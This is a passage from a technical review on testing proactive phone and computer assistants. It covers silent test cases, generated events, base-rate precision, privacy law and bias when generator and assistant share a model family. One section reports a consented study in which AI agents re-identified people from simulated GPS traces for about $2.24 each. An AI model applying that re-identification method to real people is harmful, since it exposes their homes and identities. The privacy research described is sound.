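GPT-5.4, given the whole history, met the most needs but spoke in 72 of the 300 silent timelines, compared with 13 for ProMemAgent, the researchers' own assistant. GPT-5.4 would have come first in a test with only positive timelines. ProMemAgent had the advantage of training on the other 150 scenarios, but its F1 was still 74.0% on three categories of everyday life left out of its training.

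The best evidence for matched versions comes from Xu and colleagues, who removed the part of ProMemAgent that links an earlier event to later ones that change it, such as turning off Do Not Disturb. Without these links, the assistant still met 66.7% of needs, but its false-positive rate rose from 4.3% to 14.7%. Testing on positive timelines alone would not have shown this difference.

Most of the extra false alarms presumably came from versions in which the need had already been resolved, but the paper combines the three silent versions into one rate, so this isn't certain. Separate rates would be more useful to a developer, because speaking after a need has been resolved suggests a memory fault, while speaking when there was never a need suggests that the assistant reacts only to the final event. It would also help to report the share of scenarios in which an assistant gets every version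 right, since an assistant can't raise that share just by speaking more or less often.

### Adding generated events to recorded material

A builder can also keep a real background and generate only the rare part. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) do this with video in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. They gave 348 people smart glasses and short scripts, such as one about sorting the recycling, and kept 3,477 recordings. The participants acted out the scripts in real kitchens, offices and streets. The assistant has to work out what the wearer wants to do next, such as looking up whether an item is recyclable.

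To protect privacy, the researchers didn't collect anything from the participants' phones. Instead, a language model wrote the contents of seven apps for each recording, including a calendar, messages and notes:

1. The program picks a fictional main user, five friends or colleagues, and a date and time.
2. The model writes plausible contents for each app.
3. If the script includes a cue, such as a friend's message asking whether Rosie has been fed, a separate prompt makes the model write it into the right app.
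4. The program converts the text into structured records, and corrects or rejects invalid values.
5. It merges the cue with the ordinary contents of that app.

About a quarter of the recordings have such a planted cue. The paper gives the number as both 856 and 825. All the other recordings also have generated app contents, which is a sensible precaution. If only the recordings with a cue had them, an assistant could infer from the presence of a calendar that it should look there for the answer.

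The generated parts don't always match the video. In one published example, the video shows a Christmas tree, but the generated date is 16 June. The cue is a university application deadline in the calendar. The assistant suggested looking up ideas for decorating the tree, and the researchers counted this as a failure to ignore a distraction. But a real user is unlikely to have a Christmas tree up in June, so the test case is inconsistent.

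*HALO* (2026), a benchmark of generated event sequences, has a reviewing model look for such problems. The model checks that every development has a cause, that all the facts can be true together and that nobody has already given the help. It doesn't see the intended answer, so if it can't work out a useful intervention from the events alone, it rejects the case. For a silenced call added to a recorded phone log, similar checks might find these faults:

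| Check | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| Cause | The calendar has no appointment that would explain the call |
| Device state | Do Not Disturb is off in the log at 10:31 |
| Shared facts | The recorded user is on another call at 10:31 |
| Remaining need | The recorded user has already read an email about the new building |
| Later records | A call history saved that evening doesn't include the call |
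| Format | Recorded events have times in milliseconds and the added call has a time in whole seconds |

The last fault matters most if developers train assistants on such streams, because the assistant could learn that an oddly formatted event means help is needed. Adding some harmless generated calls would prevent this. Since the recorded user can't react to the new call, the builder should score the decision at 10:31 and stop there.

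*P-ContextBench* starts with the planted facts. A second model must be able to infer them from messages and calendar entries that don't state them outright. If it can't, the program writes new ones. Once the model succeeds, the program adds ordinary errands, meals and reminders around them. This order makes contradictions easier to avoid, but the background is generated rather than recorded.

No published test seems to add generated events to real phone logs. Chen and colleagues add advertisements, scam messages and accidental taps to the user logs in *KnowU-Bench*, but a language model wrote those logs too. The nearest precedent is in computer security, where *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) describes adding fake attacks to the stored logs of a cloud service. According to the paper, this takes few resources, but the fakes may not resemble real attacks. The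 paper's best test data came from having engineers attack the system themselves.

Researchers could stage rare situations on phones in a similar way. They could call consenting participants at unannounced times while Do Not Disturb was on. The log would then contain a real silenced call and the user's reaction to it, though each case would cost far more than a generated one.

### From test scores to everyday error rates

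The eight failures that SenWorld exposed don't show how often errors occur in everyday use, because Zhou and colleagues chose its personas to cover many kinds of people, not to represent the population.

The problem is worse for precision, which depends directly on the share of cases where help is needed. In their survey *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting this share before any other result. They note that every case in PROBE, a test built from generated work documents, contains a problem to solve, so the test can't show whether an assistant stays silent when no help is needed.

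Suppose an assistant has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In a balanced test of 1,000 events, 500 call for help and 500 for silence. The assistant makes 450 correct interventions and 25 false alarms, so its precision is 450 / 475 = 95%. In everyday use, perhaps only 1% of events call for help. To estimate precision there, a researcher gives each test event a weight equal to its real share divided by its share in the test:

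- Events that call for help: 1% / 50% = 0.02
- Events that call for silence: 99% / 50% = 1.98

| | Balanced test | Weight | Per 1,000 everyday events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interventions | 450 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Missed opportunities | 50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| False alarms | 25 | 1.98 | 49.5 |
| Correct silences | 475 | 1.98 | 940.5 |

Precision is now 9 / (9 + 49.5) = 15%. The assistant behaves exactly as before, but more than five in six of its interventions are false alarms. The general formula is

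precision = r × π / (r × π + f × (1 − π))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of events that call for help. On a phone with 200 events a day, this assistant would make about two useful interventions and ten false alarms. Tang, Cao and colleagues recommend reporting false alarms per hour as well, a figure that users would find easier to judge than a percentage.

The same correction applies to recorded streams in which an unusually high share of events call for help. In the home streams of ProactiveStream, that share is 11.7%, and the assistant that Li and colleagues built on GPT-5.6 Luna has a precision of 48.6%. If the share were 1%, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed at 73.7% and 10.3%, the assistant's precision would be 6.7%.

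Reweighted results are only as accurate as the estimate of π. A generator can't be used to estimate π, because its designer chooses how often each situation occurs. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) describes generated computer logs in which 1% of the events are threats from insiders, to match the real rate, but this required knowing the real rate beforehand. For phones, researchers could label a random sample of events from a recorded stream. If 10 of 1,000 sampled events were opportunities to help, the true share would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%, and the assistant in the example would have a precision between 8% and 25%. A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but disagreement among labellers about what counts as an opportunity would add uncertainty.

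The method also assumes that the assistant makes mistakes at the same rate on the test's silent events as on everyday ones. This is a poor assumption for matched versions, which are meant to be difficult. GPT-5.4 spoke at 24% of CPMBench's silent endings, but it would surely speak less often when the display lights up or a shopping app sends a discount. Suppose its false-positive rate on such routine events is 0.5%, and only 1% of everyday silent events are as difficult as CPMBench's. Its overall false-positive rate is then 0.01 × 24% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.7%. If help is needed at 1% of events, precision is 3% using the 24% rate for all silent events, but about 51% using 0.7%.

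A builder therefore needs a separate frequency for each kind of silent event, and enough routine events to measure a low false-positive rate. By the rule of three, an assistant with no false alarms on 500 routine events could still have a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If its recall is 90% and help is needed at 1% of events, its precision could then be as low as 60%. Recorded logs contain plenty of routine events, so researchers can use them to measure everyday false alarms and generate only the rare situations.

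## Privacy and consent

Researchers need recorded logs to measure false alarms in everyday use, but these logs show where real people live, whom they talk to and when they sleep. Before sharing the logs, researchers usually pseudonymise them by replacing names and phone numbers with codes. The logs still record each person's behaviour, which is often enough to single that person out.

### How few records single someone out

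Unicity is the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out by a few records picked at random from their trace. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) measured it on 15 months of phone-network data, in which each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) measured it on three months of similar data and estimated unicity for a whole country. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021) used lists of the apps that people in 33 countries had opened over a year.

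| Dataset | What an outsider knows | People singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of 1.5 million people | 4 random points | 95% |
| Locations of 1 million people | 2 random points | 69% |
| Locations of 1 million people | 4 random points | 98% |
| Locations of 60 million people (estimate) | 4 random points | 93% |
| Apps of 3.5 million people | 4 random apps | 21.8% |
| Apps of 3.5 million people | The person's 4 least popular apps | 91.2% |

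The estimate for 60 million people comes from a statistical model. Farzanehfar and colleagues also derived a lower bound of only 22% for four points but 87% for five. They were answering a critic who had calculated that unicity would fall to about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million people. The critic's method assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person. When Farzanehfar and colleagues applied it to a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the measured figure was 69%.

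Unusual apps identify people because few people use the same combination. Suppose someone uses three apps, one used by 1 in 20 people, another by 1 in 200 and the third by 1 in 1,000. If people chose apps independently, one would expect 1,000,000 / (20 × 200 × 1,000) = 0.25 others among a million people to use all three. The true number is somewhat higher because some apps, such as a town's bus app and its clinic's booking app, tend to have the same users. Sekara and colleagues call both of their scenarios unrealistic, and treat the random apps as a baseline and the least popular ones as an upper bound. But they ignored when and for how long people used each app, and an event stream contains at least the times.

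Routines add to the privacy risk. *From Coordinates to Context* (2025), which simulates re-identification attacks on phone-sensing data, treats daily and weekly visits to the same places as a risk.

Collections for testing assistants are much smaller than these datasets, so nearly everyone in them is unique. Identifying a participant then depends on whether an outsider has any information to match against the log. A classmate who remembers three evenings with a participant might have enough.

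### From a unique trace to a name

Identifying the person behind a singled-out trace is a separate step that used to take a skilled person hours. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether AI agents can now do it in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*. They recruited 43 consenting people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of GPS readings around each person's real home and workplace. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred the two addresses from the readings, then searched public registers, directories and social media.

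The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. The researchers also searched by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 people could be identified at all, so the agents found 72% of those. On average, an attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes. In a comparable 2007 study, a researcher named about 5% of 172 drivers.

The sample is small, and the pipeline relied on a Swiss register of buildings to tell family houses from apartment blocks. Real GPS readings can be noisier than the simulated ones, which would make addresses harder to find. But the simulated traces had no real leisure stops, and a weekly visit to a sports club could help confirm a name.

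Removing names from message text does not eliminate the risk of re-identification. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites earlier work in which a language-model pipeline identified nine of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews. For example, a voicemail about a doctor who has moved to another building could narrow the search to one clinic and one morning.

According to Farzanehfar and colleagues, unicity falls only slowly as times and places become less precise. Coarser data harms the test before it does much for privacy. If a builder rounded the clinic morning's times down to the hour, the arrival, the call and the voicemail would all be recorded at ten o'clock, and nobody could score the timing of an alert.

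Replacing coordinates with categories such as "home" or "clinic" is a better compromise for most tests. The HeartSteps events in ProactiveStream use such categories, but each event still has an exact time, a temperature and a description of the weather, which together might narrow down the city.

### Health data and other people

None of the clinic morning's events comes from a medical record, yet several reveal something about the user's health. Several also concern people who never agreed to take part in a study:

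| Device event | What it may reveal about the user | Who else it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00: calendar reminder | An appointment for medical care | The doctor, if the entry names one |
| 09:40: message about dinner | Little by itself | The friend who wrote it |
| 10:21: arrival at the clinic | A visit, perhaps as a patient | Anyone known to be with the user |
| 10:31: missed call | The clinic has the user's number | The person at the front desk |
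| 10:32: voicemail | The kind of treatment, if the new building houses one department | The caller, whose voice it contains, and the doctor |

The arrival alone is ambiguous, because the user might work at the clinic or be driving a relative there. The reminder makes it much less ambiguous, and a month of similar visits would suggest a course of treatment. An assistant has to connect these events to know that the 10:31 call matters, so a stream that tests this ability also contains enough information for a stranger to connect them.

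A phone's owner can consent to sharing their own behaviour but not a friend's. In *FingerTip 20K*, participants chose which tasks to upload, but this gave no control to the people who appeared in the screenshots. If a friend's message about dinner mentions that she is pregnant, the log also contains her health data.

Leaving out message text, as EmoPhone does, removes most of this problem, but it also removes what an assistant would need to tell an urgent message from a trivial one. The remaining call and message records can still link participants. When two participants at the same university phone each other, both logs show a call of the same length at the same time, so someone who has identified one of them has a good clue to the other's identity.

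Recording programmers raises a similar issue for their employers. The 1,246 developers recorded for ProCodeBench were working on their own current industrial projects. Li, Jia and colleagues obtained the developers' consent but warn that the traces may contain companies' proprietary code.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to a research group established in the EU even if its participants live in Korea or the United States. It defines health data as personal data that relate to someone's physical or mental health, including their health care, and reveal their health status. Its recitals, which explain how to read the articles, also include information collected when a person registers for care. The clinic's reminder and voicemail probably fall within this definition.

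Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Two exceptions matter most for event streams:

- **Explicit consent.** The participant agrees to the use of health data for stated purposes. A general agreement to "phone logging" would be a weak basis for replaying medical appointments to an AI system.
- **Research.** EU or national law can permit research without consent, provided that the use is proportionate and protects the people concerned.

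The researcher also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent or a task in the public interest. Article 89 requires safeguards for research, including collecting no more data than necessary. If researchers can reach their goal with data that no longer identifies anyone, they must use it.

These rules may not cover every test of an assistant. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in an opinion on research (EDPS (2020)), describes them as giving flexibility to genuine projects that follow an ethical framework and aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing. A company that replays streams only to tune its own product might not qualify.

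Participants can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Use of their data before withdrawal remains lawful. After withdrawal, the researcher must erase the data without undue delay, unless there is another legal ground for keeping them or erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

A friend whose message about dinner appears in a user's recorded stream has rights too. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the user may keep her message on their phone, but the exemption doesn't cover a researcher who copies it. The researcher needs a legal ground other than the user's consent and normally has to inform the friend, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

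Whether pseudonymised streams count as personal data now depends partly on who holds them. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains that in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court held that such data may fall outside the definition for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The data remain personal for researchers who hold the key linking the codes to individuals.

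EU governments want to write this principle into the GDPR. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament still had to settle its own before negotiations could begin. The principle may help recipients of detailed location traces less than they hope, because they will find it hard to argue that identification isn't reasonably likely if an agent can name a person for $2.24.

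### Filtering a recording before release

Tang and colleagues describe an unusually thorough procedure for ProAgentBench, their collection of screenshots from volunteers' computers:

1. The recorder blocks sensitive applications, such as banking and medical ones, while it runs.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, checks every screenshot for names, phone numbers, email addresses, identity and bank card numbers, passwords and faces. It rates the risk and recommends keeping, blurring or deleting the image.
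3. Participants review the images that the model would keep, and decide whether to keep, blur or delete each one. They don't have to give a reason.
4. A program searches for patterns such as phone numbers and for keywords in window titles. If a participant deleted several images from one event, it checks the neighbouring ones again.
5. The researchers permanently delete high-risk screenshots and put a short description of the scene in their place. They also delete the original text that software had read from the images.

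Participants could pause the recording or leave the study at any time, and the researchers promised to delete all of a person's data within seven days of a request.

Participants apparently saw only the images that the model had cleared. They could catch something private it had missed, but could not restore a harmless image it had wrongly marked for deletion. The procedure therefore errs towards removing too much, which is sensible for privacy.

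Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may bias the data towards less sensitive work. That loss is serious for an assistant, because people use the blocked medical and banking apps to book appointments and receive fraud warnings, and a mistake there does more harm than a badly timed suggestion about a spreadsheet. On a phone, the same procedure would probably remove the clinic's reminder, number and voicemail, leaving an unexplained gap around 10:31.

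Suppose one opportunity in ten involves health or money, and an assistant mishandles 30% of those and 5% of the rest. Its true error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. If the health and money opportunities are filtered out of the test data, the measured error rate will be 5%, and the results will include none of the assistant's errors in those areas.

Scene descriptions reduce the damage because they show that something happened. A phone stream could similarly replace the call's details with "a health-care provider with whom the user has an appointment today is calling". But someone has already worked out who is calling and why it might matter, so this description can test whether the assistant speaks up but not whether it can connect the call to the appointment.

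### Who gets to use the data

Once researchers have a filtered collection, they have to decide how far to let it out of their hands.

| Form of access | Example | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | EmoPhone | The data files |
| Licensed release | ProAgentBench | De-identified screenshots and event summaries, with raw screenshots for approved researchers |
| Evaluation platform | ProCodeBench | Scores for the models they submit |

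Open release is best for checking other people's work, because anyone can inspect the events, correct the labels and rerun a test years later. It is also irreversible, because if a participant withdraws, the researchers can delete their own copy but not copies that others have downloaded.

ProAgentBench's licence allows only research and forbids commercial use, monitoring or profiling users, and attempts to identify participants. It gives the researchers grounds to act against a known offender, but it doesn't make identification harder, and someone who attempts it by running an agent on a private copy is unlikely to be caught.

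ProCodeBench avoids most copying of its traces. Its agreement with volunteers doesn't permit unrestricted public release, so Li, Jia and colleagues run a platform for academic research. Approved researchers submit a model or agent and receive its results. The traces stay on the platform, so its owners can delete a person's data in one place.

But outsiders then have to trust the labels, since they can't easily check whether a "wrong" prediction was a reasonable reading of the trace. They also depend on the owners to keep the platform running. A platform suits models that researchers can hand over as files. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the owners would have to send the data there.

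Deleting a participant's stream also changes the test. If one of the nine HeartSteps participants in ProactiveStream withdrew their data, an assistant tested afterwards would face different events from one tested before. The owner of a collection should therefore number its versions and, after each deletion, recalculate old scores from the stored decisions on the remaining streams. This works as long as the assistant keeps a separate memory for each stream.

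### Sending a stream to a commercial model

Most tests of leading assistants send data off the researchers' computers. Li and colleagues ran their assistant on ProactiveStream through OpenAI's official API. Each request contained the current event and earlier events from the last 72 hours, up to 100 events in total. The homes produce 29 events a day, so a typical request included about 87 earlier events, and the researchers sent each event to OpenAI about 88 times. A language model also wrote daily summaries and proposed habits, such as a regular evening walk, and these reveal more than the individual sensor readings.

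Li and colleagues warn that long event histories can expose sensitive routines even under pseudonyms. They advise limiting what data researchers send to outside models and following the terms under which the original data were shared. They also want researchers to protect the assistant's outputs and any inferred activities, which are easy to overlook when deleting the original log.

The provider's terms and its contract with the researcher determine how it handles the data. Before a test, a researcher needs to know how long the provider stores requests, whether its staff can read them and whether it trains models on them. Under the GDPR, a provider that handles personal data on the researcher's behalf needs a contract that binds it to the researcher's instructions. Participants should also know that an outside company will receive their data. If a participant later withdraws, the researcher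 has to account for the provider's copies of the data as well as their own.

Privacy screening can also send data to third parties. Tang and colleagues screened with Qwen3-VL-Plus, which they list as closed-source, so their unfiltered screenshots presumably went to the model's provider before participants had reviewed them. Running an open-weight model on the researchers' own machines would avoid this. It would also keep data local when testing an assistant, but only if the assistant doesn't depend on a commercial model.

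### Whether generated streams are private

A generated stream seems to avoid all these difficulties, since nobody lived the day it describes. How far this is true depends on what the generator received:

| Starting point | Example | Link to real people |
|---|---|---|
| An invented persona | *LogToPersona* | None intended |
| Survey data or published statistics | *LifeBench*, *Setoka* | Through survey answers or averages |
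| A summary of one person's log | *Act2Intention*, RG subset | One participant's habits |
| A real day shown as an example | The ChatGPT study by Krüger and colleagues | One person's apps and times |

An invented persona is the safest starting point, but language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and a made-up phone number may belong to somebody. Builders can prevent the second problem by using numbers that telephone authorities reserve for fiction.

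SenWorld shows that data generated from an invented population can't always be shared. Zhou and colleagues present their method as privacy-safe, and they never used the real-user test set to create scenarios or adjust the personas. Yet a data-governance policy prevented them from releasing the generated data, the 717 test cases, or the real data. They don't say that the generated data leaked anything, so the obstacle may be purely administrative. Either way, other researchers can't reuse the streams or check the privacy claim.

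The *Act2Intention* personas in the RG subset, however, summarise real participants' logs. If a participant swims every Tuesday and uses a rare app for a chronic illness, a good summary will mention both, and the generated days may repeat them. Removing the name from the persona protects this participant no better than removing it from the log.

ChatGPT has already copied from an example on a small scale, repeating the five most-used apps from the real day in its prompt. Popular apps such as a messenger reveal little, but four rare ones can reveal a lot, according to figures from Sekara and colleagues.

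Before release, a builder can test whether the generator copies recorded streams. One test is to divide the recorded people at random into two equal groups, use only one group as seed data, and find the real stream from either group that is closest to each generated one. If the generator has learned only general patterns, about half of the closest matches should come from each group. If 80% come from the seed group, the generator is copying individual people's streams. Another test is to plant an invented detail, such as an app that doesn't exist, in one seed record and count how often it appears in the output.

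Passing such tests doesn't prove that a stream is safe, because a cleverer attack might still succeed. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let D and D′ be two sets of seed data that are identical except that one person's records are missing from D′. A generator M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs and with D and D′ in either order,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

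In differential privacy, ε limits how much one person's records can affect the output, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit. With ε = 1, including someone's records makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

The differential privacy guarantee has to cover all of a person's records together. Some systems protect only a single record, and the protection weakens as records add up. Someone with 14 events a day for 28 days contributes 392 events. If each event has ε = 0.1, the guarantee for all of that person's events could be as weak as ε = 39.2.

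One way to build such a generator is to calculate statistics from the recorded streams, add random noise and give the language model only the noisy results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants missed a call because of Do Not Disturb. With ε = 1, the noise would typically change this count by one or two, so the result would still show that such missed calls are common. If only one participant missed a clinic's call about a changed appointment, the same noise could change the count to zero or three.

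Differential privacy hides whatever is unique to one person, including the rare situations that testers most want to keep. A builder who needs a rare event such as a call from a clinic in a differentially private stream would have to invent it and add it separately.

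## When the generator and the tested assistant make the same mistakes

When recordings don't contain a rare situation, a builder usually generates it with a language model. The assistant under test often runs on the same model or a close relative. If that model treats a silenced call from a clinic as unimportant, it probably won't include one in a stream, and an assistant built on it probably won't flag one when it occurs. The test then omits a situation that the assistant would have failed.

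### Where the overlaps occur

The tested assistant can share a model family with any of four other parts of a test:

| Shared role | Error it can cause | In the clinic morning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the events | The stream omits what the assistant handles badly | No call arrives at 10:31 |
| Setting the labels | A wrong label matches a wrong decision | The label for the call is "stay silent" |
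| Playing the user | The user accepts offers that people would refuse | The user welcomes a second alert at 10:32 |
| Judging the answers | The judge favours familiar wording or reasoning | A vague alert passes as helpful |

Several of these overlaps can occur in the same benchmark. In ProactiveBench, GPT-4o generated the events, simulated the user and was one of the tested assistants. The reward model and one of the assistants that Lu and colleagues trained both started from Llama-3.1-8B.

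Omitting a situation from a stream affects scores differently from labelling it wrongly. If the clinic's call never appears, every assistant that would have ignored it scores too high, whichever company made it. If the call appears but is labelled "stay silent", an assistant that ignores it gets credit and one that alerts the user loses a point. Relabelling the stream can correct the wrong label but can't add the missing call.

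### The arithmetic of a missing situation

An assistant's measured error is the sum, over all situations, of each situation's share in the test times the assistant's error on it:

measured error = Σ q(i) × e(i)

Here q(i) is the share of situation i in the test and e(i) is the assistant's error on it. The true error uses the real share, p(i), instead. Suppose a generator produces hard situations only a tenth as often as they really occur:

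| | Real share | Share in the test | Assistant X's error | Assistant Y's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard situations | 10% | 1% | 60% | 15% |
| All others | 90% | 99% | 5% | 8% |
| True error | | | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Measured error | | | 5.6% | 8.1% |

X looks almost twice as good as it is. The test also ranks it above Y, although Y makes fewer mistakes in real use.

With only two kinds of situation, the bias is the product of two gaps:

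measured error − true error = (q − p) × (e(hard) − e(other))

For X, the bias is (1% − 10%) × (60% − 5%), or about −5 percentage points. The bias is zero if either difference is zero. This generator would therefore give an accurate score to an assistant that erred equally often in every situation, and a generator that produced hard situations 10% of the time would give an accurate score to X. Leaving out an easy situation would make X look worse than it is.

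With many situations, the bias equals the covariance between q(i)/p(i), the ratio of generated to real share, and e(i), the assistant's error rate, weighted by the real shares. This holds if every situation in the test also occurs in real life. The measured error is too low when the generator tends to underproduce the situations where the assistant errs most. Reweighting can correct this if the test has enough hard cases to measure the 60% error rate, but a thousand events would contain only about ten. Reweighting can't correct for a situation the generator never produces.

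### The arithmetic of a wrong label

Wrong labels can reverse a ranking even when every situation is present in the right proportion. Suppose a model writes 100 hard events and mislabels 40 of them. One assistant comes from the same family and tends to err on the same events. The other is unrelated and much better:

| | Related assistant | Unrelated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 60 | 20 |
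| Errors on mislabelled events, counted as correct | 35 | 8 |
| Correct decisions on mislabelled events, counted as errors | 5 | 32 |
| Errors on correctly labelled events | 25 | 12 |
| Measured errors | 30 | 44 |

The unrelated assistant loses 32 points because it judges most of the mislabelled events correctly. The only choices are to intervene or stay silent, so any wrong decision on a mislabelled event matches the label.

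### Do models do better on their own tests?

No published study seems to have measured these biases on event streams. The available evidence comes from exam questions, translation and writing, so it applies to phones only by analogy.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks and then answer one another's as well as their own. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, then compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-written benchmark. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own maths questions and 0.058 higher on its own language questions. If the reference group averages 50%, a gain of 0.103 is about five percentage points.

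The researchers then measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the model's own labels | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions | 18% | 11% |
| Wording | 15% | 9% |

The three effects add up to more than the total bias, so these shares are approximate. Wrong labels clearly matter most here, but choice of questions might matter more in event streams. Each generator in the study had to write a set number of questions for every subject, so it couldn't leave out a subject such as algebra, but nobody has a similar list of everything that can happen on a phone.

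Better evidence that hard cases go missing comes from Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. One of these, DROP, asks questions that require reasoning about numbers in a passage. The researchers kept only valid generated questions and had people supply the answers, so wrong labels can't explain much of the difference:

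| Score on DROP | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, the generator | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier for every model. The model that generated them scored 22.5 points higher on them than on DROP's human-written questions, and the other models gained between 16.6 and 24.1 points. Comparing different companies' models would therefore not have revealed the problem. Part of the gap arose because DROP's human authors had to write questions that an earlier model couldn't answer. On the other test, CondaQA, the ranking also changed, with Llama going from first to last on the strictest measure, though with only about 44 sets of questions.

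Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language researchers which questions and edits followed the instructions better, and the researchers often preferred the generated ones. Someone who checked generated mornings of phone events one at a time might likewise approve them all without noticing that the difficult ones were missing.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found signs that models avoid writing text they translate badly. Texts that a model wrote together with their translations were easier to translate than texts it wrote alone. For texts in Bemba, a Zambian language, an automatic error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 5.3 to 4.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.1 to 3.9 for Claude Opus 4. Over a fifth of the texts Gemini wrote without translations were highly repetitive, which may explain part of its larger drop. Asking a model for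 events and their labels in one prompt could cause similar avoidance.

### Errors that different families share

Using a different company's model as the generator would fully solve this problem only if different companies' models made unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second collection with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

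Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, choosing a generator from a different company than the tested assistant may therefore protect a test less.

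This measure doesn't transfer directly to event streams, because two assistants that are both wrong about whether to intervene always agree. A better measure for streams is how often both err on the same event. If each is wrong on 10% of events and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of events. If both are wrong on the same 5% of events, they share five times as many errors as expected by chance.

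The similarity of what models write is harder to interpret. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, compared with 10% to 20% for answers to unrelated requests. But any two answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still exceeded 80% similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither study has a human baseline.

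The later study's count of ideas is more useful to a builder. Of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used many less common images, such as candles, glaciers and pickpockets. If phone situations follow the same pattern, asking more models for "a morning with a missed call" would mostly produce the same scenario. Asking for something unusual reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

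### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge model can add its own bias to the generator's. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues measured this by ranking translations from three models. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on texts it had generated than on the other models' texts. When the model that generated the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

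Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that self-preference nearly disappears for ordinary chat requests in English and Korean, which would be reassuring for most phone streams. Their figures support this for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT-4.1. In both languages, GPT-4.1 still ranked itself 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it, about the same gap as in Bemba.

The bias can also pass through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 30,000 answers from one large model or another, then had the large models judge the small ones. Their bias score would be about 20% if, for example, each judge gave the student trained on its own answers 60% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 40%.

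| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These results are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the bias was close to zero, so it isn't inevitable. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased wouldn't help. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths. Judging whether an alert was worth the interruption is much more subjective.

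### Why a model can write a test it fails

A generator has an advantage over the assistant because it can start from the answer. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) used this advantage to build difficult questions about long documents. GPT-4o first wrote a question and its answer, then spread parts of the answer across several documents and added similar but irrelevant material. A second model checked each step.

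GPT-4o answered only 55.3% of the resulting questions correctly, although it had written them and also judged the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 63.2% correctly. When the researchers simply prompted GPT-4o to write hard questions, it got 78% of those right. They had removed many questions that a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, could answer, but they filtered both sets in the same proportion, so the filtering doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o's two scores.

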